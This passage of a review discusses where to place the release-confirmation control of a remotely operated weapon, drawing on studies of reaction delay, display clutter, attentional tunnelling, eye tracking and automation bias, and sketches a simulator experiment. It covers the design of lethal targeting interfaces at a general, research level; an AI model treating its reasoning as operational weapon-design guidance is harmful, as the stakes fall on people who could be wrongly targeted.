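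Two delays remain wherever the control sits. A typical reaction takes about 0.2 seconds, according to Eisma and colleagues, so an operator cannot respond to a change in the last 0.2 seconds before firing. The camera, compression, link and display also delay the video, and the firing command takes time to travel back. If these transmission delays total 0.3 seconds, a walking person has moved about 0.4 metres from where the operator saw them. If they total 2 seconds, the person has moved 2.8 metres, which is farther than they walk during the operator's whole trip to the far button. The 0.3-second and 2-second totals are assumptions, but they suggest that on a slow link, transmission delay is a larger problem than the button's position, and moving the button would not reduce it.

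### The cost of putting things on the video

Putting an on-screen button on the target itself would minimise the distance between them, but clutter is one reason this may not be the best place. Clutter is the loss of speed or accuracy that comes from crowded, badly organised or irrelevant information. A button on the video adds overlay clutter, which occurs when one image lies on top of another. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *Clutter costs in head-mounted displays*, call this the scan–clutter trade-off, because bringing information closer saves eye movement but makes the scene behind it harder to read.

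A layer in front of the scene should interfere with searching the scene more than the scene interferes with reading the layer, because people may give priority to things that seem close to the body, which are more likely to be a threat. For a release confirmation, this is the more harmful direction, because the button is in the front layer and the civilian is in the scene. It is uncertain how far this explanation applies to a flat screen, where the button and the video are at the same distance. A flat screen also lacks the depth that helps people separate the layers in a headset, so the clutter could well be worse.

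The other reason is attentional tunnelling. *Benefits of Zero-Phase or Linear Phase Filters to Design Multiscale Entropy*, a paper on detecting attentional tunnelling in pilots, repeats the usual definition, which is staying with one source of information, one diagnosis or one goal for longer than is best, given the expected consequences of neglecting others. Wickens and colleagues give the example of the "highway in the sky", a cockpit display that draws the planned route as a path through three-dimensional space. Pooling simulator studies, they found that pilots missed 55% of truly surprising events outside the window with this display and 33% without it. To reproduce the effect in their model, they set the expectancy and value of the instrument showing the path to the maximum. A tracked target with a box around it and a live firing button could attract attention in much the same way.

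Head-up displays, which project flight information onto the pilot's view ahead, are the nearest aviation equivalent of a button on the video. Fadden, Wickens and Ververs (2000), in *Costs and Benefits of Head up Displays*, combined the available studies and found that these displays helped with most tasks. One exception was noticing events on the final approach to landing, which the displays made harder only when the events were entirely unexpected. Wickens and colleagues later found that pilots missed 36% of outside events with a head-up display and 27% without one. For the most surprising events, however, they missed 37% with the display and 48% without, a difference too small to be reliable. Some of the pilots without a head-up display had been flying with the highway in the sky, which probably made them miss more. The evidence is therefore mixed on whether overlays make surprising events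 in particular harder to notice.

Some overlays are less harmful than others. Fadden and colleagues found an advantage for symbols that line up with the objects they refer to in the outside scene, as a tracking box does but a button fixed to a corner of the screen does not. However, the driving study *Eye-Tracking-Based Evaluation of Cognitive Style and Driving Task Effects* suggests that this advantage depends on the task. Graphics that lined up with the road seemed to suit lane changes, while graphics fixed to the display seemed to suit detecting pedestrians, which is closer to what a weapon operator does just before firing.

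Moving the information off the scene may not prevent tunnelling either. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review, describes an experiment in which participants worked with or without image guidance while an unexpected surgical clip was present. Nine out of ten noticed the clip without guidance, four out of ten with guidance on a separate screen, and two, four and four out of ten in the three groups with guidance laid over the scene. Groups of ten are too small to rank the layouts, but the separate screen showed no clear advantage over the overlays, which suggests that the guidance absorbed people's attention wherever it was. If targeting aids have the same effect, moving the button off the video would reduce the clutter but leave much of the tunnelling.

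### Looking, reaching and judging

Together, the models support a firing control that the operator can work by touch, with the target's label and the arming state at the edge of the video and nothing over the scene. They don't account for accidental firing. Fitts's law describes intentional movements, and the large, close button that it predicts is quickest to press is also the easiest to press by mistake.

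The predictions about noticing are rougher than those about reaching. Wickens and colleagues extended SEEV to predict which events pilots would miss, and the predicted and observed miss rates correlated at 0.73 across six conditions. The extended model counts an event as missed if the eyes do not land on it within 7.5 seconds, a limit they chose because it fitted the data. Cockpit miss rates cannot be applied directly to weapons release, because at two fixations per second that limit allows fifteen fixations, while an operator in the last second before firing has time for two.

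The model by Wickens and colleagues also covers only noticing, which they distinguish from diagnosing what has happened and from responding. An operator who never looks away from a pick-up truck can still mistake a farmer for a fighter. The NASA program does include stages of perception beyond detection, recognising and then identifying an object, but the object's size and the visibility limit how far a person can get. In its example, a pilot in poor visibility can see that an aircraft is there but cannot make out the company logo on its tail, however long they look. A trigger on the grip might give a weapon operator another 1.31 seconds to look at the picture, but the picture might not show whether the person in it is a fighter.

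The models also cannot show whether a slower control would improve the decision. Fitts's law counts the 0.81 seconds it takes to reach the far button only as movement time, and the equation has no term for the operator reconsidering during that time.

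## Experiments on where operators look and on controls placed over or beside the video

The models predict that operators will keep looking at a live picture and look less at anything far from it. People who operate vehicles remotely report much the same. In *Guiding, not Driving*, Tener and Lanir (2025) tested a tablet interface for helping self-driving cars out of situations they cannot resolve, such as a police roadblock or a tree in the road. Of the 14 participants, 12 had operated uncrewed ground vehicles, at least eight of them in an army, and the other two had helped develop such systems.

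Instead of steering, the operator of this interface chooses a command such as "Bypass from Left", and the car works out the manoeuvre. Round white buttons for the camera and the most frequent commands lie over the video of the road, while the other commands, including "Confirm" and "Cancel", are in a separate menu. Most participants liked the buttons on the video. Three said the video was so dominant that an operator might miss a warning sign at the edge of the screen. Tener and Lanir conclude that designers should put as few elements as possible at the edge and more information on the video, where the operator is already looking.

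This is weak evidence about where to put a control. Participants clicked through a 175-screen prototype during a video call, describing what they saw. Nobody recorded their gaze or response times, and the images were too static to judge how fast other vehicles were moving. Three people thought an operator might miss a warning, but the test included no situation in which anyone could miss one. The advice is also more about information than controls, and operators can press a control by mistake.

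The participants' comments on the "Progress Slowly" command are more useful. Five wanted it changed, and one of them could not tell whether the car would creep forward and stop by itself or travel a fixed distance. He suggested drawing the distance on the video. The equivalent for a weapon would be a mark on the video showing which object it will fire at, and the button could still be somewhere else. Three participants also feared that the game-like view from behind the car would make operators careless. That worry is at least as serious for a weapon like ATLAS, which has a video-game-style controller.

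Operators' impressions of their own attention can also be wrong. In a study for the US Air Force, *Get-in-the-Zone (GITZ) Transition Display Format*, Lefebvre, Wright and colleagues (2008) had 13 people supervise several simulated drones and switch between their cameras. In some trials, the picture faded into computer-drawn terrain, and the viewer seemed to fly from the first drone's view to the second's over several seconds. In questionnaires, participants reported feeling more aware of the new scene after this animation, but they did no better on a test of what they knew about it. They moved the camera more efficiently but found and marked targets only slightly faster.

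### What soldiers watched when they had two feeds

Eye tracking avoids some of this problem because it records where people look rather than what they remember. Ophir-Arbelle and colleagues (2013), in *Is more information better?*, used it with 30 former infantry soldiers who had never operated uncrewed vehicles. The soldiers worked with video from either a drone alone or a drone and a ground robot. In the first scenario, the second feed improved their scores for both identification and orientation. In the other, it improved identification without worsening orientation. The soldiers also made fewer false reports with two feeds and found the work less mentally demanding.

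The participants' eye movements showed that they used both feeds, though probably not equally. *Single versus dual video feed displays for dismounted soldiers* (2011), a conference paper that seems to describe the same experiment, reports that participants generally preferred the ground video and that few scanned the screens in a consistent way.

When operators watch two videos, a release control placed beside one may be some distance from the other. The ground feed probably gives the better view of who or what the target is, which is a reason to put the control next to it. But that could make operators neglect the aerial feed more than they already tend to, and a person walking towards the target from behind a building may appear only in the aerial feed.

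A later experiment, *Is more information better for dismounted soldiers?* (2014), compared three layouts of the two feeds, again with 30 former infantry soldiers. The soldiers scored better with the two layouts that kept both feeds in view at once. The experiment did not involve firing, but it suggests that a confirmation window should not cover or replace a feed, because the operator would lose a source of information just before acting on it.

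Results from one set of feeds may not apply to another. In *Changes in operators’ attention allocation patterns due to the presence of alerts*, 40 infantry soldiers with combat experience watched for suspicious vehicles entering and leaving a hostile building, using visual alerts. The researchers analysed the scenarios with and without drone video separately, because adding that feed changes how people scan the display.

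### When the last switches are off to one side

*Towards a Multimodal Model of Cognitive Workload Through Synchronous Optical Brain Imaging* (İşbilir, Çakır and colleagues, 2019) describes an eye-tracking study of 14 professional operators carrying out a missile launch procedure. They worked in a training copy of a military vehicle made by the Turkish company Roketsan, without live ammunition. Eight had already trained on the vehicle, and six were using it for the first time. They used a laptop with a 15.6-inch screen to enter data, run checks and then engage a set target. The experienced operators took 444 seconds on average and the novices 560 seconds.

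Twelve of the operators had usable gaze recordings. Their eye movements were larger in the last minute than in the first, which İşbilir and colleagues attribute to a series of manual switches, towards the left of the screen, that completed the launch. The larger movements fit the prediction that a control off to one side draws the eyes away from the work. The experienced operators' eye movements were no smaller than the novices', which suggests that some training on the vehicle was not enough to prevent this.

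The study tested only one layout, so it cannot show what would have happened with the switches elsewhere. The operators also worked mainly with menus and target data rather than watching a person on live video, so although they moved their eyes farther, there was nothing in the scene for them to miss.

In a second task, the researchers gave the operators a target slightly out of range. Later, a window unexpectedly appeared in the middle of the screen with a message that the system had aborted the command. None of the novices and only 63% of the experienced operators could explain why. Two novices and one experienced operator tended to stare at the message for longer without working out the cause. The message was in about the best place for operators to notice it, but its obscure wording made it hard to understand. Operators could also fail to understand a warning such as "target lost" or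 "weapon armed", however close it is to the feed.

### Drawing on the picture

Air Force researchers have tested several ways of adding computer graphics to drone video. In *Simulation assessment of synthetic vision system concepts for UAV operations* (2006), Calhoun, Draper and colleagues asked participants to steer and zoom a simulated drone camera to find and mark targets. Symbols that lined up with places on the ground reduced the time this took and the participants' workload.

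In *Synthetic Vision Technology for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Fox, Abernathy and colleagues describe tests of such overlays on four tasks: finding landmarks around the drone, marking several targets that already had symbols on them, following a highlighted convoy route with the camera, and reading text laid over the scene. The researchers varied how often the system updated the drone's position data, from once every two seconds to 24 times a second. The overlays helped with all four tasks at nearly every rate, but performance was generally better above two to four updates a second. With slow updates, symbols can drift away from the things they mark. If a box around a walking person were two seconds out of date, it would trail them by almost three metres and might enclose somebody else.

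Another design surrounded the live video with computer-drawn terrain, so that operators could see where the narrow camera view fitted into the landscape. According to *“Picture-in-Picture” Augmentation of UAV Workstation Video Display* (2007), this cut the average time to mark a landmark by 60% and made small errors in the position of the symbols matter less. The border helps operators find a hill or a crossroads, but it comes from stored data, so it would not show a child who had just run into the street. An operator might feel well informed about a target's surroundings without seeing what had changed there.

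The Air Force tasks rewarded people for finding and marking things quickly, and do not seem to have included an event that should have made the operator hold back. An overlay may speed up routine work but make unexpected events harder to notice, as with the head-up displays that Fadden and colleagues reviewed. Faster marking is therefore no evidence that an operator would notice a late change in the scene.

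### Highlighting a target while a civilian appears elsewhere

An experiment for the US Army used a task closer to a firing decision. In *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022), 41 soldiers guarded an entrance in virtual reality, and the researchers analysed data from 40 of them. On each trial, a figure in uniform walked towards the soldier among civilians. The soldier had to judge from the camouflage pattern whether the figure was an enemy or friendly, and pull the right-hand trigger for an enemy or the left-hand trigger for a friendly figure.

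The soldiers also had to press a trackpad if a civilian appeared in one of four windows, between 12 and 31 degrees from the centre of the view. To stop them from watching only the windows, the program held the civilian back on half the trials until the soldier was looking at the approaching figure. Each soldier did 24 trials with a yellow box around the figure, 24 with a soft yellow glow and 24 with no highlighting. The highlighting was imperfect on purpose, so each civilian had a one-in-three chance of being highlighted too.

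The style of highlighting made very little difference to whether soldiers noticed the civilian in the window or judged the figure correctly, but the box seems to have slowed their decisions slightly. With the box, the figure was on average 25 metres away when they pulled a trigger, compared with 27.3 metres with the glow and 27.7 metres with no highlighting.

The clarity of the uniform mattered far more. Soldiers misjudged 6.6% of figures in a pure friendly or enemy pattern, 12.2% when the pattern was a 65% match and 50% when it was almost an even mixture. They also made more mistakes about friendly figures (31%) than about enemies (15%), so they leaned towards shooting. Moving a control would not help an operator who is looking straight at an ambiguous uniform.

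The small effect on noticing need not contradict the head-up display results, because the soldiers knew that a civilian might appear in a window and had a button for reporting it, while the pilots' worst misses were events they had no reason to expect. The civilian also had no bearing on whether to shoot, so the Army experiment could not show whether soldiers would stop a shot because of a change near the target. The experiment tested what to draw around a target, and both triggers stayed in the soldiers' hands throughout, where they could be used without looking.

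### Finding out why an operator looked away

Eye trackers record where people look but not why. An operator who glances at the edge of a screen might be searching for a button, checking a map or reacting to a flicker. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) describes a tool that combines gaze recording with the operator's own explanation. The operator watches two robots at work, each through three video streams. The tool logs a shift between streams if the gaze rests on each for at least 100 milliseconds, and a look at any other part of the screen if it lasts at least 200 milliseconds.

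Afterwards the operator watches replays that start five seconds before a shift and end half a second after it, and explains why they moved from one view to another. Large language models then label further shifts using those explanations, and the operator checks the resulting summary. Zhou and colleagues found that participants shared some gaze patterns, while others varied by person and scenario.

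On a weapon station, the 200-millisecond rule would detect most deliberate looks at a release button outside the video feed, though it might miss a very quick check. The replay could help distinguish an operator who was searching for the button from one who was reading a warning. But operators may not remember why they moved their eyes, and one who has just fired at a civilian in a simulation has a motive to remember the reason in a way that excuses the mistake, although the gaze record limits what they can plausibly claim.

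### The missing experiment and the nearest substitutes

No published experiment appears to change only the position of a weapon's release confirmation control relative to the video feed. *Target Acquisition Involving Multiple Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Carretta, Patzek and colleagues, 2009) reports four Air Force experiments on finding targets, which varied the number of videos, the help from automatic cueing and the size of the display. One of the four involved munitions that search for ground targets, but it compared human control with automated control and did not test where to put a button. Manufacturers and armies may well have run placement tests without publishing them.

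Studies of remote driving can stand in for some of this. They show that live video dominates a workstation and that operators want to know what a command will do before they give it. But Tener and Lanir argue that a self-driving car should not drive into a wall even if its operator tells it to. The car can therefore block some mistaken commands, while a gun has no such protection once the round has left. Layout may also matter less for driving. In *Robotic Displays for Dismounted Warfighters*, a field study of 31 soldiers at Fort Benning, Georgia, the type of display affected intelligence tasks that used video and a map but did not significantly affect driving a robot by remote control. A driving experiment that found no effect of button position would therefore be poor evidence that position does not matter when an operator is judging a target.

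Aviation studies offer the best evidence on how overlays affect whether people notice surprises, but their miss rates do not apply to weapon operators. Pilots look through a head-up display at a real, distant scene, while a weapon operator looks at a flat and possibly blurred picture. Surveillance studies use the right kind of picture and often the right kind of people. However, a false report in a surveillance exercise has minor consequences, and the observer can keep watching after making it. No surveillance task reproduces the moment when the operator has decided and starts to move their hand.

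### A design that would fill the gap

The experiment could run entirely in a simulator. Trained operators would watch a feed in which the machine proposes a target, and would either confirm the release or refuse. The difficulty is to vary position and nothing else, since a trigger on a grip and a button on a touchscreen feel different as well as being in different places. Two sets of layouts would deal with this:

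| Control | Close | Intermediate | Far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same on-screen button, with the same size and label | Over the video | Just outside the edge of the video | On a second screen, 36 degrees away |
| The same physical switch, with the same stiffness and travel | On the hand grip | Just below the video | On a side panel, 36 degrees away |

Comparing layouts within a row would show the effect of position. Comparing the two intermediate layouts would give a rough idea of how much the type of control matters. Each operator would use all three layouts in one row, in varying order, and practise with each until their release times stopped improving. The clips, video delay and arming step would be the same throughout.

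On most trials nothing would change, and confirming would be correct. On about one in ten, something would happen that should stop the release, such as a civilian stepping out beside the target or the target raising his hands. Other trials would include harmless changes, such as a dog crossing the road, so that operators could not succeed by stopping whenever something moved.

If the change came when the operator's hand started to move, the comparison would be biased against the trigger. By the earlier estimates, someone reaching for the far button would have 0.81 seconds to stop, while someone with a finger on the trigger would have 0.10 seconds, which is less than a normal reaction time. It would be better to time the change from the confirmation prompt and vary the delay from 0.25 to 2 seconds. Some operators with a trigger would then fire before anything changed. Researchers should count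 those trials separately, along with any in which the change came less than 0.2 seconds before the press.

The main measure would be how often operators fired despite a change they had time to act on. For each of these shots, gaze recordings and replays could then show whether the operator was looking at the control, was looking at the feed but did not notice the change, or noticed it but could not stop their hand. Moving the control closer to the feed should help in the first case and would probably do little in the second.

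Researchers would also need to record how long each release took, how often operators refused a legitimate target and how often they fired by accident. Jolting the seat with a moving platform and making operators use a zoom button between releases would give accidents a realistic chance to happen. Some clips should show a target that was wrong from the start. If operators rejected more of these when the release button was far away, that would be evidence that the slower movement gives them time to reconsider.

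Recruiting enough participants is a serious obstacle. If operators fired despite 10% of late changes with one layout and 20% with another, an experiment would need about 200 late-change trials per layout to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, according to a standard calculation. Forty operators could provide these if each completed 50 trials per layout, five of them with late changes. The estimate is approximate because trials by the same person are not independent.

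But by the second or third late change, the operators would have learned to expect more, so each operator can be truly surprised only once. Pilots with the "highway in the sky" display missed 55% of surprising events, and pilots without it missed 33%. By the same calculation, detecting even a difference that large would require about 80 operators per layout, or 240 for three layouts. The Army's virtual reality experiment had 41 soldiers. An experiment of a practical size would have to repeat the late changes, so it would mostly measure how operators handle changes that are rare but expected, and it would probably underestimate how often they would miss a real surprise.

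## Experiments on whether people check before they confirm

An operator can look at the feed with a finger on the trigger and still approve a target without judging it. The control's position affects what operators can see while they confirm, but it does much less to make them compare the feed with the machine's proposal. They press the control the same way whether or not they have compared the two. If 19 out of 20 proposals are good, an operator who approves them all without checking is usually right and saves a lot of effort.

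Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, for example by confirming a target that the software has mislabelled. It also leads to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, for example by failing to stop firing because the software has drawn no warning box around a civilian. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes an experiment in which 40 people watched gauges while doing a tracking task. All but one committed errors of commission, even though they could have checked the machine's advice.

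### Consent in cockpits and drone control

Olson and Sarter tested consent directly in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*. Thirty airline pilots flew eight descents in a Boeing 757 while responding to instructions from air traffic control, each descent with a different conflict. In some, the instruction combined incompatible goals, while in others it was sound but the automation would carry it out wrongly. The pilots were particularly bad at noticing the automation's mistakes, most of all when it did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback from the system and the pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do next.

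*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001), a paper for the US Air Force's staff college, explains why pilots easily miss extra actions taken by the automation. Pilots in highly automated cockpits tend to check the readings they expect to change, and no longer scan all the instruments. For example, some flight computers delete every altitude restriction when the pilot enters a new runway, and pilots often do not notice because they have no reason to look. In one simulator study, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the necessary information still missed the error, because the page was full of similar numbers.

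A weapon operator could make the same mistake. Suppose choosing a new target also resets the ammunition. The operator expects the gun to turn, sees it turn and confirms without noticing the other change. Putting the control beside the video would not prevent this, but a short, easy-to-read statement of everything the press will do might.

In 2002 Ruff, Narayanan and Draper ran a simulation in which twelve people controlled one, two or four target-finding drones by hand, under management by consent and under management by exception. The machine's advice was always right for some participants and right 95% of the time for the others, and nobody knew in advance which they would get. Management by consent had some clear performance advantages over the other two methods. This is a point in favour of asking for approval, but the experiment was small, and advice that was so rarely wrong gave each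 person few errors to catch.

The number of drones also matters because an operator needs time to understand each situation. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* estimated how many drones one person could manage. The estimate fell by up to 67% once the model included the time drones spent waiting for the operator, and most of that delay came from operators losing track of what was happening. Under management by exception, drones should rarely have to wait for the operator, but this loss of awareness still cut the estimate by 36%. Removing the confirmation step would therefore save less time than it seems to if the operator must still know when to intervene.

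### Wrong recommendations for missile targets

The US Navy planned a version of the Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight. *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool* describes a simple test that Cummings and Guerlain ran with 64 engineering students to decide how much the software should advise those operators. Each student received a printed table of missiles and targets and circled the missile that should go to a newly discovered target, once with the computer's recommendations and once without. The recommendations were shown as circles, with darker circles for better matches.

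For half the students, the recommendation was wrong because their briefing included intelligence that the computer's formula could not take into account. Recommendations made the students significantly faster but not significantly more accurate overall, and students made more errors when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right. They also took no longer over wrong recommendations than over right ones. Students who noticed the conflict with the briefing would probably have paused, so many may not have noticed it.

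The participants were students working from paper tables, and they faced no penalty for a wrong answer. Even so, the result led the researchers to change the design so that in the next prototype, the computer would work out which missiles had enough fuel and the right warhead, and the operator would choose among them without a recommendation. A gun turret could work similarly if its software listed objects without ranking them or calling them threats. This would remove some of the pressure to agree with the software before the operator reaches the confirmation control, but it would also lose some of the speed the army bought the software for.

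*Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues, 2010) tested the usual explanation for relying on a machine, time pressure, with a missile strike-planning task. Under pressure, people used the automation significantly more often, but their problem-solving strategies did not change significantly. This only partly supports the idea that hurried operators approve blindly, because people can ask a machine for more help without checking its answers less.

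### Changing one's mind about whether to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, made the stakes explicit by telling participants to imagine controlling an armed drone and showing them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. A symbol on each picture marked the place as enemy or civilian. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried.

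A robot then agreed or disagreed. It had introduced itself as fallible, and it disagreed in half the rounds regardless of what the pictures showed. The participant answered again, then chose whether to fire a missile. The first experiment used 135 students in a laboratory with a humanoid robot, either physically present or projected on a screen. The second used 423 Americans online and three virtual machines, one of which answered only in a text box.

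| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions about killing reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct answers after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed, participants almost never changed their answer. When it disagreed, those who changed their answer had initially been less confident, at about 49 on a 100-point scale in the laboratory, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. Online, participants reversed 65.1% of their answers even when the machine had only a text box, so a friendly face was not the main cause of the reversals. Participants were somewhat less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian", which suggests that some reluctance to kill remained in the simulation.

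Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and say that people might have been expected to ignore a machine that disagreed half the time. That criticism is a little harsh. Even a perfect robot would disagree with someone who is right 65% of the time in about four rounds out of twelve, and this one disagreed in six. Nobody told the participants whether they or the robot had been right, so deferring to a second opinion when unsure was not obviously foolish. The result is still worrying, because a real operator may have equally little evidence that the machine is bad.

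The task hardly resembles military work, and the researchers say they did not design it to. Participants had to remember a symbol and could not work out what it had been by looking harder at the final picture. An operator watching a pick-up truck can zoom in, wait for the driver to get out or ask a colleague. The experiment also had no rules of engagement or commander, and it did not recruit people with military expertise. The 58% and 67% figures are therefore not estimates of how often soldiers would give way.

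Another difference is that Holbrook's participants answered before they heard from the robot, whereas a weapon like ATLAS proposes a target first and the operator reacts. An operator who has not yet formed a view has no earlier answer to defend, so could be more inclined to agree. But the operator can usually compare the proposal with a picture that is still on the screen.

Military participants have done better in a task where they could check the advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shapes of their wings and tails. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds, then received advice from what they believed was either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine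 countries who had done the same test in 2022.

In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough to settle the question, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These percentages are of all trials, including those with good advice. For trials with wrong advice only, a statistical model that adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI predicted 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The cadets switched more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when it was described as still being tested (4.6%).

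Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, though they did not test this. They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This is weak evidence of distrust, because they counted any failure to switch as a rejection, and the number of trials suggests that the count includes people whose first answer already matched the advice. A cadet who scores well in a ten-round survey also may not check well later in a career. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* uses a comparison of Airbus and Boeing aircraft to argue that interfaces contribute to automation bias even in highly trained pilots.

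### Aids that mark a target or explain their advice

Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, tested a target-recognition aid with 70 students looking for mines in sonar pictures. The aid drew a box around anything it took for a mine. Half the pictures contained a mine. The aid was right in 83% of trials at both of its settings, but one setting gave more false alarms and fewer misses:

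| Setting | Boxes on a real mine | Boxes where there was no mine | Mines missed | Boxes that were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Few false alarms | 39 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 11 | 87% |
| Many false alarms | 45 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 5 | 79% |

With some practice, the students got 84% of the pictures right on their own. With the aid, they got 81% or 82%. When the aid was set to give many false alarms, they were significantly worse at telling mines from other objects than they were unaided. Telling students the false-alarm rate made them trust the aid more and kept their willingness to report a mine steadier, but it did not help them see which of the aid's boxes were wrong.

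Showing operators the machine's reasons ought to help them check before they confirm. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments on this, about half of them military. They found that when people responded to a machine's proposals, seeing its reasoning tended to improve their performance and understanding without adding to their workload, although results varied between tasks.

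The benefit of showing people how software reached its advice is less certain for the errors that matter most here, in which people accept bad advice. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 people chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. The software recommended one, and was reliable either 65% or 90% of the time. More detail about its calculations stopped people from rejecting good advice from the 65% version, but not from accepting bad advice from the 90% version. Some theorists regard accepting a reliable aid's advice unchecked as sensible, since checking takes effort and seldom finds an error, but confirmation before firing exists to catch those rare errors.

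In a follow-up with an aid that was right 80% of the time, *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) let people choose when to see the extra detail. They hoped that people who asked for an explanation would read it properly. In two experiments with 161 students in total, participants asked for it on 41% of missions, and 33 never asked. They asked more often when a mission looked difficult. Labelling a mission "high risk", which meant that a wrong choice lost them more bonus money, made no reliable difference to how often they asked.

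People who had the choice were no more accurate than those given a fixed display. In the first experiment, people who always saw the detail accepted good advice more often (92% of the time, compared with 88% with less detail) but did not reject bad advice more often. Tatasciore and colleagues note that, across all their experiments with this task, more detail does improve accuracy, so the 2025 result is not evidence against explanations in general. It does show that an explanation can persuade people to agree without helping them reject bad advice. A label such as "tank: turret and gun barrel detected" directs the operator's eye to the features that support it, which may make a mistaken operator more confident.

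### What a partial check achieves

Suppose that a system proposes 200 targets and 20 of them are wrong. The operator rejects half the wrong targets and 5% of the right ones, which removes 10 of the 20 wrong targets and 9 of the 180 right ones. That leaves 181 approvals, of which 10 are wrong, or 5.5%. With no check, 10% would be wrong. These figures are invented, and so are the other operators in the table:

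| Operator | Wrong targets approved | Right targets approved | Wrong share of approvals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approves everything | 20 | 180 | 10% |
| Rejects 19 targets at random | 18.1 on average | 162.9 on average | 10% |
| Rejects half the wrong targets and 5% of the right ones | 10 | 171 | 5.5% |
| Rejects 80% of the wrong targets and 10% of the right ones | 4 | 162 | 2.4% |

The check is worth having because it prevents ten wrongful attacks, but nobody could tell from a log of refusals whether the operator had made it. The operator who refuses at random turns down exactly as many targets as the one who halves the errors, but prevents hardly any errors. Telling the two apart requires knowing which targets were wrong, and in war that information may arrive late or not at all.

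Speed can also cancel the benefit of checking. If the software lets the unit handle 600 targets in the time it once needed for 200, with the same error rate and quality of checking, the operator approves 30 wrong targets. That is a lower percentage than with no check, but it means more wrongful attacks than the 20 that would have resulted from the shorter list unchecked.

The example makes two assumptions that are probably generous. It treats the operator's errors as separate from the machine's, but a blurred picture that misleads the software may mislead a person too. It also assumes the operator would check just as well if the machine improved. If only 2 of the 200 targets were wrong, the same operator would catch one of them and refuse about ten good targets. A commander who saw those refusals might well press the operator to approve more, and the operator might agree.

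### Moral buffers

Cummings worries about whether operators feel responsible for their answers, as well as about automation bias, which concerns whether they get those answers right. She argues that an interface can act as a "moral buffer", a layer between people and their actions that lets them feel less accountable for harm. An earlier article, *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* (2004), applied the idea to weapons that need human input only when their goal changes.

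Her argument begins with distance. The military psychologist Dave Grossman holds that people resist killing most at close quarters and least from far away, and that a screen or thermal sight adds emotional distance to the physical kind. Cummings also cites Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an authority figure told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. She reports that 35% refused when the victim was out of sight and 70% when the victim was visible. (The 70% comes from a version in which participants also had to press the victim's hand onto a metal plate. When the victim was merely in the same room, 60% refused.)

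People tend to treat complicated automation as if it had a will of its own, especially when it acts without much explanation. Researchers interviewed 29 computer science students and found that even they held computers partly responsible for errors. An operator who thinks this way can tell themselves that the system chose the target. Cummings compares this to a hospital program that predicts which patients are beyond treatment. Its designers meant for doctors to consult it, but after a long run of accurate predictions, overworked staff might let its predictions determine who stays on life support.

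She thinks small design choices can add to the effect. One military planning tool offered help through a cheerful cartoon dog, and she objects to anything that makes planning a strike feel like a game. Quick, effortless controls can also add to the effect. People tap a touchscreen to skip a song, and the same gesture may feel just as unimportant when they confirm a strike.

Cummings infers this from related findings and presents it as a possibility. None of the studies she cites changed a weapon's interface and measured how responsible people felt. Physical distance may also be a poor guide to emotional distance. A drone crew that watches a family's house for a week sees more of the people inside than an artillery crew that fires at a grid reference. If seeing the victim creates resistance, the moral-buffer argument is a reason to choose a control that keeps the operator's eyes on the feed,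 because a switch on a side panel gives them somewhere else to look at the moment of firing. A designer could address the ease of the press separately, by making the action more deliberate while keeping the control close to the feed.

### Delays, second steps and stated reasons

Holbrook and colleagues suggest borrowing "cognitive forcing functions", steps that make people think before they accept advice. One is a compulsory period of reflection before the machine gives its answer, and another is to give the answer only on request. They cite an experiment in which such steps reduced overtrust in a program for planning healthy meals.

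Their own results suggest that time to reflect will have a limited effect. Participants could study the final picture for as long as they liked and had to answer before the robot did, yet most still switched to its answer when it disagreed. Reflection helps only if the operator has useful information, so a five-second lock on the release button could be useful if the operator can spend it examining a clear feed. If the picture is poor, the operator will mostly make the same guess five seconds later.

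Operators learn to tap through a second confirmation step, and the best evidence of this habit comes from ordinary computers. In *Trained to Accept?*, Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell described a 2010 field experiment with more than 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. They varied the wording and appearance of a consent request, and users accepted more readily when it looked like a software licence agreement. Years of clicking through such agreements had apparently taught them to accept anything similar, even though people who install a privacy tool presumably care about what they agree to.

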